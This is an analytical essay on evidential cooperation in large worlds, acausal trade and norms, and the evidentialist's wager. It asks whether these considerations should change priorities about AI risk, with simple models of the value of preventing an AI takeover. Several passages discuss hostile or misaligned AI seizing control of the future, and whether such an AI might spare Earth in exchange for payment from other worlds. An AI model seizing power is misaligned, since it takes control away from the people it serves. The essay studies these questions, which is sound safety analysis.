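A rise of a third is a lot to expect of a stranger. In a large world, however, her choice is also evidence about other agents who share her values, so she has to consider them too. Suppose a million agents share her values and a million share her counterpart's. Her helping might raise the chance of helping by 3 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second. Then 30,000 more agents in the first group would each give up 10 units, which she would count as a loss of 300,000, while 20,000 more in the second would each provide 30, a gain of 600,000. Her own 10 units are negligible by comparison. If the chance rose by only half a percentage point in the second group, the gain would be 150,000, less than the loss,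 and she should not help.

With equal numbers on each side, her choice therefore has to be more than a third as informative about the strangers as about the like-minded, however weak both connections are. Oesterheld points out that if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. But that total doesn't settle whether cooperating is worthwhile, because some of those 10 million may share our values and be giving something up.

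Someone might therefore object that her choice is evidence only about near copies of herself, who want the same things and have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that an agent's decision theory doesn't determine its values, so a sadist and a philanthropist could both follow EDT. He mentions Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that decision theory must consider more than causation but have significantly different values. Their example shows that people with different values can accept similar theories, but it doesn't show how much either man could learn about the other's choice from his own.

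Unlike acausal trade, ECL doesn't require an agent to help the same agents who help her. If Alice can help only Bob, Bob only Charlie, and Charlie only Alice, all three gain when they all help.

### What the formal model adds

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem among players who don't know each other's values or circumstances. Each player belongs to a type and assigns probabilities to the others' types. When there are many players, the calculation can ignore what one player achieves in her own universe. A compromise benefits her type if she expects to gain more from other types than she expects to lose from players of her own type who also compromise.

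In the earlier example, suppose everyone's choices match, and let q be the share of other players who she thinks hold the other set of values. General cooperation is then worth 30 × q − 10 × (1 − q) per player, which is positive when q is above 1/4. Her counterpart does the same calculation from his side. If both think the population is evenly split, both expect to gain. If each thinks that 80% of the other players share their own values, neither expects to gain, so there is no deal. Treutlein concludes that differences in belief can reduce the gains from trade. He accounts for doubts about whether others reason superrationally by adjusting the same probabilities, so a stranger who would never cooperate is treated the same as one who doesn't exist.

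Players can also choose how much to give. Suppose there are two types of player with equal resources, and each gets value proportional to the square root of the resources used, so four times the resources produce twice the value. If each player expects a fraction p of the others to be of the opposite type and gives away a fraction x of its resources, its expected value per player is (1 − p) × √(1 − x) + p × √x. This is highest when x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

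| Expected share of the other type | Resources given away | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein calls this pattern a "double decrease", because when partners are rarer, each also contributes less. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains from trade are larger and shrink more slowly as partners become rarer. The value of ECL therefore depends partly on how quickly distant civilisations run out of good uses for their resources, which nobody knows.

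Agents in different circumstances must also agree on how to share the gains. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) warns that superrationality breaks down when agents are not identical, since a simple decision then turns into a negotiation. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who send each other cake but cannot talk. Call them Anna, Ben and Clara. Anna likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Ben likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla but has three vanilla cakes. Clara likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. If a cake of a player's less preferred flavour is worth 1 (for Clara, either flavour), these are some of the possible outcomes:

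| Division | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own cake | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Anna gets three vanilla, Ben one strawberry, Clara one of each | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Anna gets two vanilla, Ben one strawberry, Clara the rest | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

All three players prefer every exchange in the table to keeping their own cake, but each has a different favourite. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Treutlein proves that they must do this to reach an outcome where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off. But he argues that one common way to choose the weights, putting everyone's values on a standard scale, can leave some players worse off than if they had never cooperated. He suggests using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains.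 It might serve as a Schelling point, an option that people pick without communicating because it stands out.

Even this requires players to agree on what would happen without a deal, and a player who could threaten the others might claim a larger share. A subgroup may also do better by making its own deal. Treutlein shows that when each player's contributions to everyone's values add up, some stable compromise always exists if subgroups expect outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for the subgroup. If they expect outsiders just to pursue their own values, a stable compromise may not exist.

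Treutlein represents superrational reasoning with dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, each player chooses the action with the best expected result, given what each option implies about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but the concept is very permissive, because any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium also qualifies. The model shows that agents can consistently believe their choices are correlated, but it doesn't establish whether they are.

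### Do human choices go together with anyone's?

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth. He would not assume his own answer to Hofstadter's letter nearly determined everyone else's, and he thinks the decisions of people who take acausal reasoning seriously do not correlate strongly with those of the average person. People on Earth also usually know something about each other and can reward or punish each other later, so they have ordinary reasons to cooperate.

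He cites an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that might suggest otherwise. When players in a prisoner's dilemma learned that the other player had defected, 97% of them defected too. When they learned that the other had cooperated, 84% defected. But when they did not know, only 63% did. We would expect this if some of them treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, because that evidence becomes worthless once they know what the other player chose. If they had wanted to return favours, they would have cooperated more when they knew the other had cooperated than when they did not know. The standard explanation is that the players were irrational. Even if they reasoned superrationally, the experiment doesn't measure how closely their choices matched, so it can't show whether anyone reaches the threshold of a third.

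The strength of the connection depends on why a person acts. Someone who bandages her arm to stop it bleeding learns nothing about whether people with healthy arms use bandages. Similarly, someone who helps distant agents because she accepts the argument for ECL learns only about agents who would consider the argument and might be persuaded, not about those who have never heard of it or who reject it. She can't exempt herself either. In Oesterheld's example, a man called Dennis adopts the rule that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis, but the others can reason in the same way about their own names.

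It is difficult to identify the reference class, meaning the group of agents whose choices match ours. Oesterheld compares this to a problem in Kant's ethics, which requires working out the general principle an action expresses, something nobody knows how to do precisely. On a sceptical view, the reference class for most human decisions is tiny and consists mainly of copies of the same person in other possible universes, because people don't follow a clean decision theory and their attitudes to risk, money and ethics all influence what they do. If this view is right, the agents in our reference class mostly share our values, so there is little to trade.

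Defenders reply that the choice can be made more abstract. Two civilisations may have completely different options, but both can decide whether to give weight to the values of distant agents who do the same. That decision looks much the same from anywhere, so it may correlate more widely than a choice about cake or money. The reply is plausible for adopting such a policy but less convincing for carrying it out, when each civilisation must decide how much to give up and what counts as having done nothing.

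Another worry is that some agents may tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because if we learned that one distant agent had cooperated, we would normally expect slightly more cooperation from the rest. It is also mathematically impossible for the average correlation between agents' choices in a large group to be more than very slightly negative, though it can be strongly positive. For example, if Anna always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Clara, then Anna and Clara must always do the same thing.

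### Do human choices go together with an AI's?

Today's language models learned about decision theory from human writing, so a person and a model could respond similarly to the same argument for ECL. Several models also cooperate with similar players in toy games. But some of those models cooperated even when the similarity score was random, and Kimi moved towards CDT after training against its own copies. A person's choice to cooperate gives her little evidence about an AI that defects because it follows CDT, or one that decides whom to help based on a label.

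A superintelligence would also know much more than a person does. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her answer to Hofstadter when a postal worker, who predicts such answers almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. If she believes him, her own cooperation no longer gives her evidence that the others will cooperate. An AI that has read the records of what humans did is in the same position, though an updateless agent might cooperate anyway.

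An AI without that disposition could still have a reason to be generous, because it would not know what agents elsewhere were doing. It might take the values of evolved species into account because doing so would be evidence that those agents were generous too, and people on Earth might benefit. A person's choice is evidence that the AI will do this only if the AI's reasoning resembles hers. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its choice matches hers, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. Then d is 0.1, and in a one-to-one exchange the help she hopes for must be worth more than ten times what she gives up. In the example it is worth only three times as much. No measurement supports even the one-in-ten figure, since nobody has observed a superintelligence making such a choice.

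### Unknown values and doubts about EDT

Even agents whose choices match perfectly can't help each other if they don't know what the others want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, since a mind that had nearly all of them but lacked boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A well-meaning stranger could easily miss a value like that when trying to help us, and so could we when trying to help it.

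Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem. He believes a repetitive but happy world would still be much better than one full of suffering. A cooperator also doesn't have to satisfy any particular species, as long as she provides something many agents want. Her chances depend on how values are distributed. Most guesses will miss if values form a few tight clusters with nothing in between, but a slightly wrong guess will still help somebody if they fill a compact region. He expects the gaps between human religions and political camps to be partly accidents of history, which other civilisations may fill. Evolution and culture offer some clues about what those civilisations value. He also recommends leaving much of the work to our descendants, who should understand these questions better. That is sensible, but it leaves people today with few specific instructions from ECL.

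Another objection is that the argument fails if CDT is right, because our choices cause nothing in places we can't reach. Oesterheld does not choose between EDT and other non-causal theories, and argues that superrationality works under most of them. FDT offers only doubtful support, because it has no settled account of when a near copy counts as running the same procedure. Some defenders also appeal to the evidentialist's wager, which gives EDT great weight in a large world even if EDT is probably false.

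Oesterheld adds that CDT supports a weak version of ECL if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. A CDT agent can cause its own future versions to cooperate, and these will spread over many branches. This gives it no reason to cooperate with agents who already exist elsewhere. Experience can't show whether causal decision theorists are right. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and does well, they will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that the person could have done better by defecting.

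Critics also suspect that ECL multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number, as Pascal's wager does. Oesterheld compares it instead to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. We can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. In the same way, a small chance of a connection with each of many agents makes a connection with some of them likely. The comparison holds only if the chances are fairly independent. If our choices are evidence about all of these agents or about none, depending on which decision theory is right, then having more agents doesn't make success more likely.

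The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the research group that published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. This is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, because a group may set a topic aside for many reasons.

### Norms instead of trades

Critch thinks people interested in acausal cooperation pay too much attention to deals between two parties. In *Acausal normalcy*, he advises a civilisation to ask what distant civilisations would broadly agree on, because acting on that would satisfy many of them at once. Civilisations could also settle on norms against harming each other and refuse to deal with those who break them. He considers moral philosophy the closest thing humans have to this, since philosophers ask what beings who reflect on how to behave would conclude.

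Critch's main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent from those on the other side before crossing one. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Most people think a rule about asking before entering someone's home matters more than a rule about following fashion, and Critch thinks this is because only the first concerns a boundary. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

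This approach reduces the problem of unknown values, because a civilisation can leave others alone without knowing much about what they want. But it applies most naturally to agents who can reach each other. A civilisation that will never meet us cannot cross our borders, so it can respect the norm only in how it treats its own neighbours. Critch also expects that what is common will come to seem right because it is a natural Schelling point. He used the term again in the title of a 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*.

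Kosoy, who reviewed *Acausal normalcy*, agreed that it is useful to consider the whole community of distant agents. She was less sure that its norms would resemble human morality, which has been shaped by conditions on Earth. For all we know, she wrote, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, and we would be breaking a norm against them without realising it. She found the emphasis on boundaries somewhat plausible but said Critch had offered little compelling mathematics for it.

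Bostrom makes a related argument in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. Powerful beings elsewhere, such as advanced civilisations or their AIs, may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for the cosmos. If so, he argues, humans may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and should not insist that human values prevail everywhere. The moral reason doesn't depend on any particular decision theory. The prudential one requires either that these beings could reach us or that their conduct is somehow correlated with ours. Both require guessing what the beings want, and Kosoy's spirals show how badly such a guess could go wrong.

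Even if such norms exist, a hostile AI might not follow them. Kosoy doubted that a paperclip maximiser would be kind to humans even if it followed them. The usual reason to be kind is that others will be kind in return, which matters less to an agent with little to fear. Other civilisations might also not see humans as deserving kindness, either because we are not advanced enough or because of how we treat animals. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms. He points out that most people would endorse them, yet people often treat each other badly.

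## Why do many people say acausal considerations should not change decisions about AI risk?

Critch takes distant civilisations seriously enough to guess at their norms, but he does not think those norms should change people's priorities about AI. Many others who have thought about acausal reasoning agree, but for different reasons. Some think acausal incentives do not exist, and others think they exist but are negligible. A third group accepts that they may be large, but thinks the best thing to do about AI is the same with or without them.

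### What makes a question a crux?

A question is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change what they do. Whether it will rain is a crux for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for someone who always carries one. People who say acausal incentives are not a crux mean that taking these incentives into account does not change which action is best.

An acausal incentive, whatever its size, changes a choice between two options only if it favors the otherwise worse one by more than the gap between them. Suppose a donor thinks a gift to an AI safety project would do 100 units of good and the same gift to a hospital would do 60. If acausal considerations add 200 units to each, they outweigh everything else she considered, but she still gives to the safety project. If they add 50 units to the hospital alone, she switches. If she were instead choosing between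 two safety projects worth 100 and 99.9 units, a consideration worth 0.2 units could change her choice, although most people would call it negligible.

To show that acausal incentives do not exist, someone would have to show that no agent, human or artificial, ever has a reason to act for the sake of a response it cannot cause. The basilisk's failure does not show this, because it depends partly on what humans cannot know. To show that the incentives are negligible, someone would have to estimate their size, and saying that opposite threats cancel out does not do that. Someone who claims only that the incentives are not a crux does not have to settle whether they exist or how large they are, but does have to compare the options that people actually face.

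Greenblatt makes a similar claim about a different question in Redwood Research's notes on deaths in an AI takeover. He thinks people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether they think it is 10% or 90% likely to cause literal human extinction. The difference between 25% and 90% is more than five billion lives, but either figure is ample reason to try to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt limits the claim to moderate disagreements and to "typical worldviews".

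### Does acausal reasoning recommend ordinary decency?

Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that, on most common views about AI safety, acausal considerations are not particularly dominant. He expects them to push people slightly further towards values they already hold, such as nonviolence, honesty, charity and mercy. He thinks they neither solve the problem of surviving advanced AI nor make it less important in some surprising way.

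He also considers the worry that norms shared across the cosmos might forbid a species from preserving itself. He answers that most species that exist do so because they want to, so they would not have agreed to a rule against their own existence. This is a good reason to doubt that any such norm forbids survival altogether. It is a weaker reason to doubt norms that limit how a species may secure its survival, since species that want to exist could accept such limits.

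Agreement about general values also doesn't guarantee agreement about particular decisions. Nearly everyone favours both honesty and safety, but a team testing whether an AI would seize power may have to mislead it about whether the test is real. How much weight honesty deserves then affects what the team should do, and even a weak consideration could settle a close case.

Critch arrives at his norms partly by asking which human values other civilisations would be likely to share, so the norms naturally resemble human values. If Kosoy is right that distant norms may depend on facts nobody on Earth knows, the correct advice could be quite different. But an unknown norm can't change anyone's decisions until somebody discovers it.

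One reader of Critch's essay thought people could probably work out these norms, but that the norms were not relevant yet. The reader argued that the years before superintelligence are not a settled state whose rules all the parties have thought through. Critch agreed, at least in the sense that people seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon. On that view, acausal norms do little to protect anyone while people are making the decisions that matter most.

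### Does bargaining power come from solving alignment?

Under Matolcsi's proposal, successful civilisations would give resources to hostile AIs in exchange for sparing humanity. A participant in the discussion of this proposal gave another reason to carry on as before. A civilisation will have resources to offer only if it keeps control of its own AI. Trade between worlds may therefore make success more valuable, but it doesn't change how worlds rank from better to worse. On this argument, people who want to bargain with distant AIs should still try to control as much of the future as they can.

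Matolcsi agreed that getting more control over the future was a good way to gain bargaining power, and that working out the details of these trades was probably not the top priority. Another participant thought the trades should still make people with ordinary moral views less worried about a takeover, because there was a reasonable chance that the trades would save many lives.

A simple model helps to show when this would affect a decision. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Let the whole future under human control be worth 1, and let:

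- p be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover
- c be the share of the future that a successful civilisation pays out to AIs elsewhere
- s be the chance that an AI that takes over spares Earth
- e be the value of a spared Earth relative to the whole future

The expected value of the future is then:

- V = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)se

V rises at a rate of (1 − c) − se as p increases. Avoiding a takeover secures the future minus the payment (1 − c), but people give up whatever they would have had after a takeover (se).

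Suppose that c is negligible and s is 0.5. Someone who values every star system equally would consider a spared Earth worth almost nothing compared with the whole future, so e is close to 0 and the marginal value of raising p is about 1. If someone cares mainly about the people alive today, e might be 0.9, which makes the marginal value 0.55. Both people want to avoid a takeover. Raising p would have negative value only if se were greater than 1 − c, which would require a takeover to be almost harmless by that person's own standards.

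So acausal trade gives neither of them a reason to want less safety if they could have it without giving up anything else. But people have to choose between safety work and other things. Suppose that someone with e at 0.9 could either raise p by one percentage point or do other work worth 0.7% of the future. If she thinks a hostile AI would never spare Earth, the safety work is worth 1%, so she should choose it. If she thinks the chance is 0.5, the safety work is worth only 0.55%, so she should do the other work. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is that payment from other worlds would persuade an AI to spare Earth. For the person with e close to 0, the safety work is worth nearly the same whatever that chance is, so it should not affect the decision.

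She might also try to raise s. A small increase in s is worth (1 − p)e, which depends on how likely a takeover is. With p at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the gains, in hundredths of the whole future's value, are:

| Value of a spared Earth (e) | One percentage point more of p | One percentage point more of s |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | Near 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

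When e is 0.9, raising s is worth more than raising p if p is below about 0.39. But raising s may be harder than raising p, and perhaps nobody knows how to do it.

Under this model, how much Greenblatt's claim about fatalities matters also seems to depend on values. Let s be the share of people who can expect to survive a takeover. If e is 0.01, raising s from 10% to 75% barely changes the marginal value of p, which falls from 0.999 to about 0.993. If e is 0.9, the same change lowers it from 0.91 to 0.325. Someone who cared mainly about people now alive could reasonably change her plans if s were revised this much.

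These results treat s as fixed, but successful civilisations are the ones that pay, so s may depend on p. As a crude example, let s equal p. The marginal value of p, again ignoring c, is then 1 + e(1 − 2p). If e is 0.9 and p is 0.2, this is 1.54, which is higher than it would be without trade because each additional success also helps pay for rescues elsewhere. If p is 0.8, it is 0.46, because most of the remaining worlds would be spared anyway. The first figure supports the participant who saw trade as a multiplier on success, but it applies only if a person's work raises the share of worlds that succeed, not just the odds in a single world that has no influence on who pays.

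### Can the question wait for wiser successors?

Many people would rather leave acausal trade to an aligned AI, if humanity succeeds in building one, because it should have plenty of time and far more ability to work on the problem. The philosophy is unsettled, and a mistaken commitment might be hard to undo. *Acausal normalcy* offers some support for waiting. Critch expects distant civilisations to tolerate delay, arguing that probably everyone would prefer norms that newcomers can discover in the time they have. If so, acausal trade could matter enormously to our successors without changing what anyone should do now.

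Wei Dai argued in his reply to *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that the argument that reassures humans would no longer apply once people had developed advanced AI, aligned or not. An aligned AI acting on people's behalf might be able to tell real threats from empty ones, which would make the AI worth threatening.

Dai also thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. People would then be relying on an AI to solve a problem to which it was already exposed. This is a reason to care about the conditions under which they hand the question over, but not a reason to respond to a supposed threat today. An aligned AI could put off thinking about distant agents until it understood the risks, but only if its makers had built it to be that careful or it saw the need in time. In a commitment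 race, it might feel pressed to settle its policy first.

Some deals also become impossible if people wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this case for ordinary agreements between people or states, which courts or mutual inspection might enforce. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. Similarly, two great powers might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them advanced AI will favour.

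In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1. Each power's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A guaranteed 100 units is then as good as the gamble. The two powers therefore need only 200 units between them to be willing to make a deal, which leaves 9,800, or 98% of the total, as a surplus to divide. More generally, if one side's chance of winning is q, the surplus is:

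- 10,000 − 10^(4q) − 10^(4(1 − q))

The surplus shrinks to 60.2% of the total when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 8.8% when it has a 99% chance. Waiting for news therefore reduces the expected surplus, even if nobody can predict the news. If the odds are even today and both sides learn by next year which of them has a 90% chance, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60.2%, whichever side it is.

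Forethought acknowledges that people might make such deals before they are wise enough to. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people soon sold theirs for trivial sums. Possible safeguards include capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, and voiding deals that were unwise even given what the parties knew at the time. Forethought doubts that any of these would be completely reliable, but still favours allowing some early deals.

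Insurance between civilisations also depends on not knowing who will succeed, but nobody can enforce it. Updateless successors could honour such a bargain whether or not anyone commits to it now, and a commitment made today may not bind other kinds of successors. Waiting would prevent the bargain only in an intermediate case, where an AI could bind itself before learning the outcome but would see no reason to do so afterwards. Even then, the important decision is what the AI's makers let it learn and when, which is very different from people bargaining with distant agents themselves.

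### Does it help to reject evidential decision theory?

A causal decision theorist can consistently reject ECL as a reason for her own acts. But a hostile AI may not share her decision theory, and it may spare Earth if it is updateless and expects something in return elsewhere. She therefore still has to estimate s in the model above.

Someone who favors causal decision theory (CDT) but has any doubt about it may not be able to ignore evidential decision theory (EDT) in her own choices. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should generally act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They reason that similar agents elsewhere raise the stakes if EDT is right but not if CDT is right.

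They use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the two theories value the options as follows:

- on EDT, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so one box is better by 8.8 lives
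- on CDT, taking both boxes is better by 1 life

Suppose the altruist gives EDT a probability of only 1%. Weighted by probability, the case for taking one box is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and the case for taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives. She should take both boxes unless something multiplies EDT's stakes by 11.25, from 8.8 lives to 99.

Similar agents facing similar choices could make up the difference. If her taking one box makes another agent 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, that adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives on EDT and nothing on CDT, so it would take 1,025 such agents to supply the missing 90.2 lives. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number and cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives of normal length. It is much harder to say how many of those people would face such choices and how closely their choices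 would match hers.

### Why hedge between decision theories?

The wager depends on hedging, which here means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false when much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues give two cases in support. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. They expect most people would leave the gum, because leaving it loses only the gum on CDT, while taking it might lose a million lives on EDT. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and the gum. In this case taking both boxes seems better, although EDT still recommends taking only the opaque box and CDT recommends taking both.

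In another example, an agent is about to choose between the boxes of medicine. For $5, she can first read a book from the year 10,000 that contains a convincing proof of the correct decision theory. Under each theory, the $5 is a waste, because the theory already gives an answer. But refusing to pay seems reckless when lives depend on the choice, which suggests that a reasonable person takes her uncertainty about the theories into account.

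To hedge, she also has to measure the stakes on a common scale. That is difficult for rival moral theories, because they disagree about what is valuable. But EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use when averaging over outcomes, so they can share one set of values, and a life saved counts the same on both.

However, anyone who hedges between decision theories needs a further theory about how to weigh them, and she may be unsure about that theory too. One possible answer is to act on whichever decision theory she finds most probable and never hedge. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress of theories a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They argue only that if someone ought to hedge, she should generally follow EDT.

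### How far does the wager go?

Hedging can favour EDT even when the altruist thinks EDT is almost certainly false. If she gives it a probability of one in a billion, then with the same 1-point correlations, about 11 billion similar agents would still be enough to outweigh CDT. That is far fewer than Bostrom's 10^16. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate a decision, and many would take this result as a reason to reject the wager. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who avoids fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs, and may have to let her ranking of options depend on remote events she can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. This argument may rescue the wager for someone who gives EDT a tiny probability, but someone who gives it 20% or 30% doesn't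 need it.

Others object that some agents who reason like the altruist may have opposite goals. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who makes the same choice as she does and gives his winnings, half the size of hers, to a cause that undoes her good work. Adding the twin lowers EDT's stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's stay at $10,000. They doubt that such cases matter in practice, because with vast numbers of similar agents it would be a striking coincidence if the good and bad effects nearly cancelled out.

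A critic of the wager answered that the altruist doesn't know whether good twins or evil twins are in the majority. If she thinks both equally likely, the two possibilities average out and her choice gives her no good news overall. This is a sound objection to relying on the coincidence alone, since an imbalance can't guide her choice if she doesn't know its direction. She has a little evidence for good twins, because the one agent she knows to reason as she does, herself, shares her values. If she expected 51% of the similar agents to be good twins and 49% to be equally powerful evil ones, she would need about 51,000 agents instead of 1,025. The wager can survive that, but it then depends on a small difference that nobody has measured.

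An infinite universe would contain enough similar agents, but then totals could not show which choice is better. If infinitely many people receive doses, the total is infinite whether each person gets ten or one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing larger and larger regions around the agent and asking which choice remains better as the regions grow. This method favours taking one box. But it also implies that two worlds with the same people, all equally well off, can differ in value merely because those people are in different places. They conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably end up with a view that supports the wager.

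One could also argue that EDT deserves no weight at all because it gives plainly wrong advice. In the case of the blackmail letter about a possible scandal, for example, an EDT agent pays even though paying achieves nothing. Someone replied that this standard is too strict, because every decision theory might give plainly wrong advice in some case.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes a Dutch book against EDT, a set of bets that a follower of the theory accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The agent may wake several times without remembering the earlier occasions, and her choice at each awakening is evidence about what she does at the others. Memory loss is not essential, because two similar agents who bet from a joint account without communicating would also accept bets that guarantee a loss. The paper calls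 the result a serious blow to EDT. It suggests that followers of EDT might apply the theory only to cases where a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, though it is unclear whether they can do so coherently. That restriction would do little to help the wager, which relies on the correlation between similar choices.

None of this reduces the probability of EDT to zero, and Treutlein notes that any nonzero credence in EDT may be enough for a wager in favour of taking ECL into account. The wager applies equally to FDT and other theories that respond to non-causal correlations. But following EDT need not change what an altruist does about AI. Suppose safety work is worth 5 units to her and another project 3, and choosing either one would be equally strong evidence that a thousand agents who share her values make the same choice. The totals are 5,000 and 3,000, so she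 chooses safety work, as she would under CDT. To reverse the order, choosing the other project would have to be better evidence of help from agents with different values. If that help added 4 units per agent, the project's total would be 7,000. An altruist who accepts the wager therefore still has to look for decisions about AI in which the options differ in this way.

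## Which policies would change if acausal incentives mattered?

The options may differ in this way for several decisions about AI: how fast to build it, how much effort to put into preventing a takeover, what to teach AI systems about bargaining, and what to promise them. Causal reasoning already supports some options over others in each decision, and acausal reasoning might strengthen, weaken or reverse that support.

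### How fast to build advanced AI

On causal reasoning, going slower is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a takeover enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting. Suppose someone cares mainly about people alive today and expects that AI under human control would soon cure most fatal diseases. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so she treats a year's delay as a loss of 0.75% of a good future. If she thinks a takeover would leave nothing she values, she should accept the delay when it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

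If acausal trade makes her think a hostile AI might spare Earth, each percentage point of risk matters less to her. In the earlier example, where lowering the risk by one point was worth only 0.55% of the future, the delay would have to lower it by about 1.4 points to be worthwhile. If the delay would lower it by one point, she should now go ahead instead of waiting. Someone who cares about how many star systems people eventually settle should accept the delay for almost any gain in safety, with or without acausal trade, because waiting a year loses so little of the reachable universe.

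Acausal reasoning can also favour delaying advanced AI. In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024), Chi Nguyen argues that soon after developing advanced AI, humanity may make decisions that affect its dealings with distant agents. If those decisions are hard to reverse, people have a reason to want more years to prepare for them.

In contrast, a commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggested that powerful beings probably want to exist, so it may be best to help them come into existence. The commenter was highly unsure about this and asked which beings people should help. Even if we knew which, the argument would have little bearing on how fast to build AI, because an AI built in 2045 exists just as much as one built in 2035. It would favour haste only if the AI wanted to exist as early as possible, as Roko's AI did, and then the objections to the basilisk would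 apply again.

### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

*Eric Neyman's Shortform* puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that a future without one goes extremely well at 20%. Neyman multiplies the two because he thinks most of the future's possible value lies in worlds where it goes extremely well. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point then raises the chance of an extremely good future by 0.20 points. Making a human-controlled future one point more likely to go extremely well raises it by 0.75 points, but he thinks very little safety work aims at this. He adds that someone who put the risk of takeover at 90% would probably reach a different conclusion.

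His formula has no term for the value of a future under AI control. Let u be that value as a share of an excellent future. The expected value of the future is then:

- 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × u

Lowering the risk of takeover by one point is now worth 0.20 − u points, and raising u by one point is worth 0.25. Even if u is zero, improving what happens under AI control by one point is worth slightly more than lowering the risk by one point, because on Neyman's figures a future under human control is usually disappointing. But a point of u is a hundredth of the value of an excellent future, which may be very hard to secure from a hostile AI. Preventing a takeover would gain nothing if u were 0.20, and would be worth twice as much as Neyman's formula implies if u were −0.20.

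Acausal trade could affect u, but people disagree about the direction. In 2024 Neyman asked others who work on alignment whether, by their values, a world under misaligned AI "rounds to zero". One respondent expected such a world to be much worse than a human-controlled one, and guessed that perhaps half of the value it did have would come from acausal trade and the other half from what the AI itself valued.

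The respondent also gave some guesses that they called incredibly unconfident. Without acausal trade, human control would keep about two thirds of the value of a future shaped by the respondent's own considered values, and AI control would keep about a ninth, so avoiding an AI takeover would gain five ninths. If trade doubled the AI's figure to two ninths, the gain would fall by a fifth, to four ninths. But distant agents would presumably trade with a human-controlled civilisation too, and if that also added a ninth, the gain would return to five ninths. Acausal trade may therefore have little effect on how much anyone should do to prevent an AI-controlled future, even if it provides half of that future's value.

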